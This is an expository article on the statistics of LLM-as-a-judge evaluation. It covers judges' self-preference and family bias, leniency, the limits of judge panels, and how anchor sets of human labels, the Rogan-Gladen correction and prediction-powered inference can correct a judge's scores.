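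Frequent disagreement between two judges suggests that at least one is unreliable, but it doesn't show which. Agreement is weak evidence that both are right. Han and Kim recommend using a second judge to screen for bad judges, and a small set of human labels to find out which judge suits the task.

### Where differential leniency comes from

A judge favours some models over others when the models differ in a way that affects its scores more or less than it affects people's scores. For example, if a judge never checks citations, a model that often invents court cases benefits more than a careful one. In the marketing study, the judges often ranked OpenAI's o3 near the top, while the practitioners ranked it in the middle. Bhat and colleagues link the judges' preference to prompts that rewarded clarity and structure.

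Uniform leniency can also become differential leniency at the top of the scale, because even a lenient judge can't raise a 5. Model A in the example averages 4.2 out of 5 for accuracy, so many of its answers must already score 5, and A would gain less than B and C. This effect alone could produce a pattern like the second judge's.

The judges in Han and Kim's data favoured different companies' models. The table shows the share of wins each judge gave to a company's systems minus the share the voters gave them, in percentage points, with ties counting as half a win.

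| Judge | Anthropic | Google | OpenAI | Mistral | Alibaba |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | +10 | +8 | −2 | −16 | −19 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | +7 | +9 | 0 | −15 | −17 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −10 | +13 | +10 | −7 | −3 |
| GPT-6 Luna | +25 | −11 | −7 | −13 | −15 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | −11 | +16 | +13 | −11 | −6 |

The Opus, Sonnet and Flash-Lite judges favoured their own company's systems, but Haiku marked down other Claude models, and Luna, an OpenAI model, strongly favoured Anthropic's. These differences were large enough to move systems several places. For example, the voters ranked Claude Opus 4 seventh of the nine systems, while the Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 judges ranked it fourth.

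Breaking the results down by company showed that the disagreements were systematic. Kendall's tau would not have revealed this, because with only nine systems, randomly scattered disagreements could have produced every tau that Han and Kim observed.

### Measuring self-preference

Self-preference is a judge's tendency to score its own outputs higher than equally good outputs from other models. Family preference is the same tendency toward the outputs of related models, such as other versions from the same developer.

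Two simple ways to measure self-preference give misleading answers. Suppose the second judge in the example is model B. One method compares the judge's score for its own answers (4.12) with its average for the other models (3.88), which suggests a self-preference of 0.24. But people also thought B was better than the average of the other two, by 0.14. The other method compares the judge's score for B with the human score, which gives 0.40. But the judge was also generous to A and C, by an average of 0.30. Allowing for either the difference in quality or the general leniency gives the same answer:

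0.24 − 0.14 = 0.40 − 0.30 = 0.10

Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025), in *Play Favorites*, make this adjustment with a regression, which also separates self-preference from family preference:

judge's score = α + δ + β × human score + γ × own + λ × family + η + error

Here "own" is 1 if the judge generated the output, and "family" is 1 if a different model from the judge's family generated it. Both are 0 otherwise.

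| Term | Meaning |
|---|---|
| α | A baseline shared by all judges |
| δ | The judge's general leniency or severity |
| β | How much the judge's score rises when the human score rises by one point |
| γ | Self-preference |
| λ | Family preference |
| η | An adjustment for the criterion, such as completeness |

When β is 0.8, γ is 0.25 and the other terms are zero, an output that people score at 0.50 gets 0.40 from the judge if another model wrote it and 0.65 if the judge wrote it.

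The regression covered 5,364 outputs from nine models, which also acted as the judges. Three trained people scored each output on six criteria. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet both favoured their own outputs, and the GPT and Claude judges favoured other models from their own families. Two older Claude models showed almost no self-preference, and Llama 3 8B was harsher on its own outputs, especially on faithfulness to the source. These models are all old now, so the method is more useful than the findings about which models were biased.

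The self-preferences were small, but so were the differences between models, with most average scores between 0.90 and 1.00. A gap of 0.02 between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o would have been about the same size as the self-preference, so self-preference could decide which of them ranked higher.

Both the model judges and the human raters gave longer answers higher scores. Once the regression included the human scores, length no longer predicted the judges' scores, so length does not explain the difference between the two.

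The regression assumes that the human scores are a good measure of quality. If they are noisy, the estimate of β will be too low, and the regression won't fully adjust for real differences between outputs. A judge that writes unusually good answers will then seem to favour itself more than it does. Agreement between the human raters was low on average (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.28), although all three gave the same score 81% of the time. As a check, Spiliopoulou and colleagues replaced the human scores with averages from judges outside the family they were testing and got similar results.

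### Four judges of medical answers

*Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (Afrasyab, 2026) shows how one judge's preference can affect a small leaderboard. Afrasyab deleted the second half of the user's last message in 50 health conversations and had four models respond to each, producing 200 responses. An appropriate response would point out what was missing, express uncertainty or ask a question instead of answering confidently. GPT-5.5 was originally the only judge, but Afrasyab then had all four models judge the same responses. The table shows the percentage of responses that each judge considered appropriate.

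| Responding model | Judge: GPT-5.5 | Judge: Opus 4.8 | Judge: Grok 4.3 | Judge: Gemini 3.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 94 | 94 | 90 | 92 |
| GPT-5.5 | 86 | 78 | 67 | 64 |
| Grok 4.3 | 84 | 78 | 74 | 74 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 72 | 72 | 56 | 72 |

GPT-5.5 came second when it was the judge, but it beat Grok by only one response out of 50. Opus rated the two equal, and the other two judges rated Grok higher. Grok came second in the average of all four judges and in the average of any three.

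GPT-5.5 rated its own responses 16 percentage points higher than the other judges did. It also rated other models' responses about 5 points higher, which leaves 11 points specific to its own responses. Grok rated its own responses 5 points lower than the other judges did, but it marked other models' responses down by even more. After the same adjustment, Grok slightly favoured its own responses, by 4 points.

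To test whether this pattern was due to chance, Afrasyab tried all 24 ways of pairing the four judges with the four models, treating each judge's paired model as its own. The real pairing produced the largest self-preference, which gives a p-value of 1/24, or about 0.04, the smallest possible with four judges. For GPT-5.5 alone, the evidence was too weak to rule out zero self-preference. Because the study included only one model from each company, the results could reflect a judge's preference for its own responses or for its company's style.

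Two independent clinicians and Afrasyab, who is a physician, labelled 50 of the responses without seeing which model had written them or what the judges had decided. The clinicians considered 52% and 70% of the responses appropriate, Afrasyab 54%, and the four judges between 66% and 84%. All four judges were clearly more lenient than the stricter clinician, but only GPT-5.5 was clearly more lenient than the other clinician. The sample had only about 12 responses from each model, so it gives some evidence of the judges' general leniency but very little about which models they favoured.

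### Favouritism or better answers?

A model judge that scores its own answers above its rivals' may be right, because a strong model is likely to write better answers.

Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*, found that differences in answer quality can badly distort measures of a judge's preference for its own model family. Judges from four open-weight families (Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Yi) compared answers from every pair of families to 194 prompts, in both orders, which produced 9,312 judgments. No judge compared its own answers. The natural measure of preference is how much more often a judge chooses its own family than the other families. By this measure, Qwen seemed heavily biased (16 percentage points) and Yi not at all (−0.4). But the results correlated at 0.95 with the quality of each family's answers. Judges from every family tended to choose Qwen's answers,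 so the Qwen result partly reflected answer quality rather than bias.

Keeping the answers the same and changing the judge separated each judge's preference for its own family from the quality of the answers. Qwen's answers received 62.0% of the available support from the Qwen judge and an average of 54.4% from the others, a difference of 7.6 points. Yi's answers received 49.7% from the Yi judge and 42.1% from the others, also a difference of 7.6 points. The quality of Yi's answers had completely hidden its judge's preference. The Gemma judge's preference was 8.4 points and the Llama judge's was 3.4. Families next to each other in the overall ranking differed by only about 4 points, so a preference of this size could move a family up a place if its own judge were the only judge.

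A judge might still favour answers from its own model family because it detects real strengths that other judges miss. Awuni and colleagues tested this with people who compared answers without knowing which models had written them. Adding the human verdicts to a regression barely changed the family effect (0.370 log odds without them and 0.382 with them). This makes quality a less likely explanation, but the two people whose labels were used agreed on only 66.5% of the items, and the test used only those items. These raters could have missed smaller differences in quality.

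Tasks with checkable answers, such as arithmetic, allow a stricter test of self-preference, because a judge that prefers a wrong answer can't be choosing it for its quality. Awuni and colleagues cite earlier work that used such tasks and found that some apparent self-preference arose because the judge's own answers were better.

Familiarity may explain part of the preference. A language model assigns a probability to each piece of a text (usually a word or part of one), and a higher probability means the text is more predictable to the model. On average, judges assigned about twice the probability to each piece of an answer from their own family as to each piece of one from another family. Adding this measure to the regression reduced the family effect by 61%, from 0.299 to 0.116. The researchers warn that this doesn't prove familiarity causes 61% of the preference. Good writing might also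 be more predictable, for instance.

### When people have favourites

Human raters can also favour answers written by other humans. In the Rwandan study, clinicians scored answers from five models and a local clinician. They favoured the local clinician's answers with an odds ratio of 2.65, enough to turn a 50% chance of a top mark into 73%. The raters may have recognised a familiar way of writing, or the local clinician may have given better advice for Rwandan conditions. As with model judges, the odds ratio alone isn't enough to tell which.

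This kind of favouritism matters most when a ranking includes people as well as models. Compared with raters who favour human answers, an impartial judge will seem too generous to the models. If the raters mark all the models down equally, the order of the models won't change, but a model that writes more like a clinician could be marked down less.

A model's reputation can have a similar effect. In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (Morabito, McDonald and colleagues, 2026), 162 people each worked with one of six models after reading a description of a model that was equally capable, more capable or less capable than theirs. Before starting, those who read about a more capable model rated their model's intelligence at 5.46 out of 7 on average, compared with 4.79 for those who read about a less capable one. The gap narrowed after three tasks but didn't close. The quality of the finished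 work, as scored by GPT-5, depended on the model they used, not the description.

According to the study, public leaderboards may also reflect what raters expect of each model. This is less of a concern on Chatbot Arena, where visitors vote before they see the models' names. It is a serious concern when colleagues fill in a questionnaire about each model and know which one is new and expensive.

### Why a panel of judges may not help much

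Averaging several judges reduces the errors that they don't share. If k judges have equally large errors, and the correlation between any two judges' errors is ρ, the panel is as accurate as

effective number of independent judges = k / (1 + (k − 1) × ρ)

With a correlation of 0.44 between judges, nine judges are equivalent to only two independent ones, and even an unlimited number would be equivalent to only 2.3. Han and Kim cite a 2026 study by Guneet Kohli that describes its panel in the title as "nine judges, two effective votes". The study found that the best single judge did at least as well as the panel.

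Han and Kim looked for shared errors among Haiku, Luna and Flash-Lite. In comparisons where none of the three called a tie, all three disagreed with the voter 15.8% of the time, while 3.5% would be expected if their disagreements were independent. However, each comparison had only one human vote, and when a voter picks an answer that most people would consider worse, three good judges will all disagree with that vote without being wrong. The judges shared much less error in their verdicts on pairs of systems, where voters' quirks average out. All three were wrong about the same pair only once in 23.

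The medical study has clearer evidence because more than one clinician labelled each response. All four judges approved 31 of the 50 responses, but the stricter clinician approved only 74% of those 31 and the other clinician 84%. When a response counted as appropriate if at least two judges approved it, the panel's kappa with the stricter clinician was 0.30, compared with 0.55 for Grok alone. When all four judges had to approve, it was 0.56. All the judges were too lenient by this clinician's standard, so the panel stayed lenient when two approvals were enough and became stricter when approval had to be unanimous. These differences are uncertain because the study had only 50 responses.

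Judges that are equally lenient towards every model don't change the ranking, but judges that favour or mark down the same models can, because averaging doesn't remove a bias they share. In Han and Kim's data, the five judges ranged from 11 points below the voters to 25 above for Anthropic, and their average differed from the voters by only 4 points. All five marked down Mistral and Alibaba, so their average was still 12 points below the voters for each company. A majority vote of the five judges produced a ranking with a tau of 0.78 with the human ranking, lower than the 0.89 for Haiku or Flash-Lite alone.

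The choice of judges on a panel can also change the ranking. Awuni and colleagues compared a panel with one judge from each family to panels in which a judge was related to one of the two models it was comparing, and the winner changed in 18.5% of comparisons. In the balanced panel, each family still benefits from its own judge, but that judge has only a quarter of the votes. A family preference of 3.4 to 8.4 points therefore adds only 0.9 to 2.1 points to the family's average, too little to reverse the order of families that are 4 points apart. Balancing works only if every ranked family has a judge on the panel. Neither Mistral nor Alibaba had one among Han and Kim's five judges, which may partly explain why both did worse with the judges than with the voters.

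## Can a small set of human scores correct a model judge?

To correct a model judge, an evaluator uses an anchor set, a sample of outputs that both people and the judge score. The evaluator measures the judge's errors on this sample and adjusts the judge's other scores accordingly, assuming the judge makes similar errors on the other outputs.

### Correcting numeric scores

The simplest correction subtracts the average offset on the anchors from every score the judge gives. A linear correction also adjusts the spread:

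corrected score = a + b × judge's score

Classical linear equating, a method from educational testing, sets a and b so that the corrected scores have the same mean and standard deviation as the human scores. A least-squares fit instead sets them to minimize the sum of the squared differences between the corrected and human scores. Equipercentile equating replaces a judge's score at, say, the 30th percentile with the human score at the 30th percentile, so the correction doesn't have to follow a straight line.

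Sunkavalli tested these methods on the Brazilian exam essays. Each of 200 trials used a random set of anchor essays to correct the twelve judges, then used 400 other essays to test the corrections. The table shows the typical error on the 1,000-point scale, averaged over the judges.

| Correction | Anchor essays | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 191 |
| Mean offset | 10 | 167 |
| Mean offset | 30 | 162 |
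| Mean offset | 100 | 160 |
| Linear equating | 100 | 154 |
| Equipercentile equating | 100 | 178 |

Ten anchors achieved most of the improvement, and the next ninety added little. The reason is that subtracting the offset doesn't reduce the variance of a judge's differences from the human scores. If those differences have a standard deviation of s, the typical error after correction with n anchors is

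s × √(1 + 1/n)

The 1/n term accounts for the error in estimating the offset from n anchors. With s = 159, the formula gives 167, 162 and 160, which match the errors in the table. With unlimited anchors, the error would fall only to 159.

The remaining error is disagreement about particular essays. A judge may score one essay 200 points too high and the next 150 too low. Some of this disagreement is the human rater's error, since each essay had only one human score. A judge's offset can also vary with essay quality, as it did on some of the English sets, and a single number can't correct that variation.

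Linear equating did slightly better than subtracting the offset, but the difference was too small to be certain. Judging by the published figures, the method called linear equating appears to have been a least-squares line. The human scores had a standard deviation of about 180, and the judges' average correlation with them was 0.515. A least-squares line would then leave an error of 180 × √(1 − 0.515²) = 154, while matching the human spread would leave 180 × √(2 × (1 − 0.515)) = 177. Equipercentile equating's error of 178 is therefore about what any method that matches the human spread would produce with correlations this low, because stretching a judge's scores to that spread also stretches their errors. Sunkavalli attributes the poor result to overfitting instead.

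The remaining error matters most near a pass mark. With a pass mark of 600, Amazon's Nova Lite wrongly failed 56% of all essays and wrongly passed 1%. After an offset correction with 100 anchors, it wrongly failed 10% and wrongly passed 16%, so about a quarter of its decisions still differed from the human ones.

If the evaluator applies the same correction to every model, none of these methods changes the ranking, because a linear correction with a positive slope keeps scores in order. The evaluator therefore needs separate anchors for each model. In the running example, the second judge added 0.40 to model B's score but only 0.20 to A's. If the differences between this judge's scores and the human scores on single answers have a standard deviation of 0.8, measuring the gap between the two offsets to within 0.20 takes about 120 anchors per model. Establishing A's lead of 0.04 after the correction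 would take about 3,100 per model.

### Correcting pass rates

For yes-or-no verdicts, the correction has to allow for two kinds of error. Sensitivity is the share of good answers that the judge passes, and specificity is the share of bad answers that it fails, with human verdicts deciding which answers are good. A judge's pass rate includes good answers it rightly passed and bad ones it wrongly passed:

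observed rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

Solving for the true rate gives

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this formula in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) applies it to model judges and shows that a judge with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7 overstates the pass rate of any model whose true rate is below 75% and understates it above 75%. This narrows the measured gap between weak and strong models, even though the judge's error rates are the same for every model.

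A judge's error rates can also differ between models. In this example, the judge passes 80% of each model's answers but misses more of the second model's mistakes, perhaps because that model writes more convincingly.

| | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's pass rate | 80% | 80% |
| Sensitivity | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Specificity | 0.70 | 0.55 |
| Calculation | 0.50 / 0.65 | 0.35 / 0.50 |
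| Corrected pass rate | 77% | 70% |

The two models tie on the judge's verdicts, but the first is really 7 points better. An evaluator who measured the error rates once and used them for both models would still get a tie, because the formula's inputs would be the same for both. The corrected score for each model would be 77% with the first model's error rates, 70% with the second's, and about 73% with error rates measured on a pool of anchors drawn equally from the two models.

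The same approach works for scales with more than two scores, but it needs a table of how often the judge gives each score to items with a given human score. For a five-point scale, that means estimating 20 rates. Lee and colleagues simulated a judge that avoided the ends of a six-point scale for reviewing papers. Out of 1,000 papers, 250 deserved a "weak accept", but the judge gave that score to 312. A correction based on 200 anchors lowered the estimate to 265. Another 300 papers deserved a "weak reject", and the corrected estimate of 280 was about as far off as the judge's count of 322.

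### Shared or separate calibration

Sharing one set of error rates among all models is tempting because a new model can join the leaderboard without any new human scoring. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, analyses the risks. The analysis uses a measure of judge quality called Youden's J, which is sensitivity + specificity − 1. It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one whose verdicts have no connection to the truth. If two models share the same error rates, then

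corrected gap between models = observed gap / J

J is positive for any judge that does better than chance, so applying the same calibration to both models can widen the gap between their scores but can't reverse it. If the judge has put the two models in the wrong order, calibration keeps that order and makes the gap look even larger.

Fiedler also derives the error from using another model's calibration:

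error = [true rate × difference in sensitivity − (1 − true rate) × difference in specificity] / J

Here each difference is the model's own value minus the borrowed one, and J is also borrowed. Correcting the second model in the example with the first model's error rates gives an error of 0.30 × 0.15 / 0.65, or 0.069, which equals the whole gap between the models. Dividing by J makes the error larger when the judge is poor. With a J of 0.3, the same difference in specificity would cause an error of 15 points.

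Fiedler tested this on questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark with known answers. Two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, worked through the questions. Mistral Large, one of two judges, then read their reasoning without the final answer and decided whether it led to the correct answer. A third of the questions served as anchors. The table shows Gemma's lead over Qwen in percentage points, with 95% intervals.

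| | Biology | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| True lead | +4.8 | +0.3 |
| Judge's verdicts, uncorrected | −12.7 (−17.3 to −7.9) | −4.6 (−7.8 to −1.6) |
| Corrected with Qwen's error rates | −33.0 (−49.3 to −19.4) | −8.9 (−15.6 to −3.0) |
| Corrected with each model's own error rates | −0.2 (−63.5 to +52.8) | −3.7 (−17.6 to +8.1) |

In biology, the judge put the models in the wrong order, and the shared correction more than doubled the error, from 17.5 points to 37.8. Mistral's J was 0.38 on Qwen's answers but only 0.09 on Gemma's. Using separate error rates for each model removed the false confidence, but dividing by a J of 0.09 made the interval too wide to be useful.

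The mathematics results are more worrying because there was less warning. The judge's J was 0.40 for Gemma and 0.52 for Qwen, and the 95% interval for the difference included zero, so an evaluator could easily have decided that sharing was safe. Yet the shared correction gave Qwen a clear lead when the models were practically tied. Fiedler recommends reporting J for each model and the difference between them, but treats a small difference as necessary but not sufficient for sharing a correction. Checking the difference also requires anchors from every model, which removes much of the saving from sharing.

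### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference, which Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, corrects a model's average without estimating sensitivity or specificity:

estimate = judge's average on all outputs + average of (human score − judge's score) on the anchors

In the running example, the second judge's average for B is 4.12. If people score B's anchors 0.40 lower than the judge does, the estimate is 3.72. This is the same as subtracting an offset measured on B's own outputs, but the method also comes with a margin of error. If the judge scores N outputs and people score n anchors, then

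variance of the estimate = variance of judge's scores / N + variance of (human − judge) / n

A judge can score thousands of outputs cheaply, so the second term usually matters most. If the judge is poor, its differences from the human scores can vary more than the human scores themselves. The evaluator would then do better to ignore the judge and average the human scores.

A tuned version, called PPI++, avoids this problem by deciding how much weight to give the judge:

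estimate = human average on the anchors + λ × (judge's average on all outputs − judge's average on the anchors)

If the judge scores the anchors higher than the rest of the outputs, the anchors are probably better than usual, so the formula lowers the human average. Setting λ to 1 gives the original method, and setting it to 0 ignores the judge. With the best λ and unlimited judge scores, the variance is 1 − r² times the variance from human scores alone, where r is the correlation between the judge's scores and the human scores.

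Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* that, in large samples, even the original version has a smaller variance than the sensitivity and specificity formula. The table applies their variance formulas to the two models that appeared to pass 80% of the time, assuming 200 randomly chosen anchors per model and unlimited judge verdicts.

| Method | 95% margin on the true gap of 6.9 points |
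|---|---|
| Human verdicts only | ±8.6 |
| Sensitivity and specificity, measured separately | ±11.0 |
| Prediction-powered inference | ±7.2 |
| Tuned version | ±6.7 |

Only the tuned version can establish the gap, and it does so narrowly. The sensitivity and specificity formula does worse than ignoring the judge because it uses the anchors only to measure the judge's error rates and does not directly use how many anchors the human raters passed.

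Lee and colleagues show that the formula still works if the anchors contain a different share of good answers than the test outputs, as long as the judge's error rates stay the same. An evaluator can therefore add bad answers to the anchors to measure specificity more precisely. Prediction-powered inference, by contrast, needs anchors that are a random sample of the outputs under test.

Lee and colleagues also checked when their correction beats human verdicts alone. Their condition implies that a judge with equal sensitivity and specificity needs both to be above about 0.85, however many answers it scores. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena votes met the condition, although Claude Opus 4.6 came close. GPT-4.1-mini met it on AlpacaEval, where judging was easier.

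The tuned version also did best in Fiedler's tests. In mathematics, it estimated Gemma's lead at −0.9 points, with an interval of −8.4 to +5.9. In biology, it correctly put Gemma ahead but overestimated the lead at +14.9 points, and the interval of +5.9 to +23.7 excluded the true lead of 4.8. The second judge, Gemma 4 31B, gave a similar overestimate. Both judges used the same split of questions into anchors and test items, so one unlucky split could explain both overestimates.

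The method also works for measures other than a simple average. *Statistically Reliable LLM-Based Ranking Evaluation via Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) adapts it to evaluating search engines, where people label individual documents but the evaluator wants to know what share of the top results for each query is relevant.

In *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, Arawjo (2026) offers rules of thumb based on simulations. The method is worthwhile if r² is at least 0.4, and the judge is too poor to use if r² is below 0.2. Arawjo's software reports no statistics if there are fewer than 15 human labels. The twelve judges of Brazilian essays had r² values of 0.22 to 0.31, between the two limits. With those judges, 100 human scores would be as informative as 128 to 146 human scores alone.

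Arawjo also warns against running significance tests on uncorrected judge scores, even when the judge agrees well with people. For many measures of agreement on numeric scores, the risk of a false positive was highest when agreement was "almost perfect". This is probably because a very consistent judge adds little random noise, so a small bias is enough to produce a significant result.

### How many human labels can a judge save?

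If the judge has scored an unlimited number of outputs, adding its scores to the human labels multiplies the effective number of labels by 1 / (1 − r²), where r is the correlation between the judge's scores and the human labels. With the judge, 100 human labels are as informative as 133 without it if r is 0.5, and as informative as 526 if r is 0.9. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) prove in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* that no other unbiased method can do better when verdicts are yes-or-no and the outputs for humans to label are chosen at random, unless it uses information about the individual prompts.

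They then show that r² can't exceed 0.5 when the judge's verdicts are correct no more often than the answers of the model it evaluates. In that case, the judge can reduce the number of human labels needed by at most half.

Suppose a model answers 90 of 100 questions correctly, and a judge gives the correct verdict on 90 of the 100 answers. How useful the judge is depends on which ten answers it misjudges.

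| Judge's ten errors | What 100 human labels are worth |
|---|---|
| Passes all ten bad answers | 100 |
| Passes five bad answers and fails five good ones | 125 |
| Fails ten good answers | 180 |

In the first case, the judge is useless because it passes everything, even though it agrees with people 90% of the time. In the last case, it fails every bad answer but also an equal number of good ones, so half of the answers it fails are good. A strong model makes few mistakes, and a judge that makes just as many has trouble separating the model's bad answers from its good ones.

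A weak judge can reverse a ranking. Suppose the judge's answers to a set of yes-or-no questions serve as the answer key, and every model correctly answers the questions the judge gets right. A better model also correctly answers more of the questions the judge gets wrong, but each of those answers counts as an error, so the best model gets the lowest score.

In tests on the MMLU and MT-Bench benchmarks, the possible saving stayed below half except when leading models judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. On MMLU it was often far below half. Savings increased when judges gave a probability instead of a yes-or-no verdict, but stayed below half when the judge was weaker than the model it evaluated.

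The limit is less strict for judges that make fewer mistakes than the model. If a judge makes half as many, each human label could be worth up to four. A judge can make fewer mistakes when checking an answer is much easier than producing it, or when the judge is newer than the model it scores. But even a more accurate judge may not save many human labels. In the example with two models at 80%, the judge's verdicts are right 89% and 83% of the time, while the models' true pass rates are 77% and 70%. Yet 200 human labels are worth only about 376 for the first model and 298 for the second.

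### Who scores the anchors, and when to repeat them

All of these methods treat the human scores on the anchors as correct. If one person scored them and that person is half a point stricter than suitable raters typically are, every corrected score will be about half a point too low. The models stay in the same order, but a model that should score 4.2 could miss a release threshold of 4.

If the person scoring the anchors especially likes model B's style, correcting each model separately will carry that preference into the corrected ranking and can change the order. With the variances in the running example, one person's taste leaves a margin of ±0.39 on the gap between two models, however many anchors that person scores. Four people sharing the anchors would reduce this part of the margin to ±0.20. The usual formulas for the corrected margin omit this part because they account for errors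 in the judge's scores but not in the human scores.

A correction also applies only to the judge version, prompt and rubric that produced the anchor scores. Sunkavalli corrected Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Sonnet 4.6 separately, using 100 anchor essays for each. This reduced the false 133-point drop between them to 0.1 points on average, although any single correction could still be wrong by about 13 points in either direction.

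A new judge version may not need new human scores, because the evaluator can run it on the existing anchors and recalculate the correction. Adding a new model to the leaderboard takes more work, because people have to score a sample of its outputs before the evaluator can tell whether the judge favours it.
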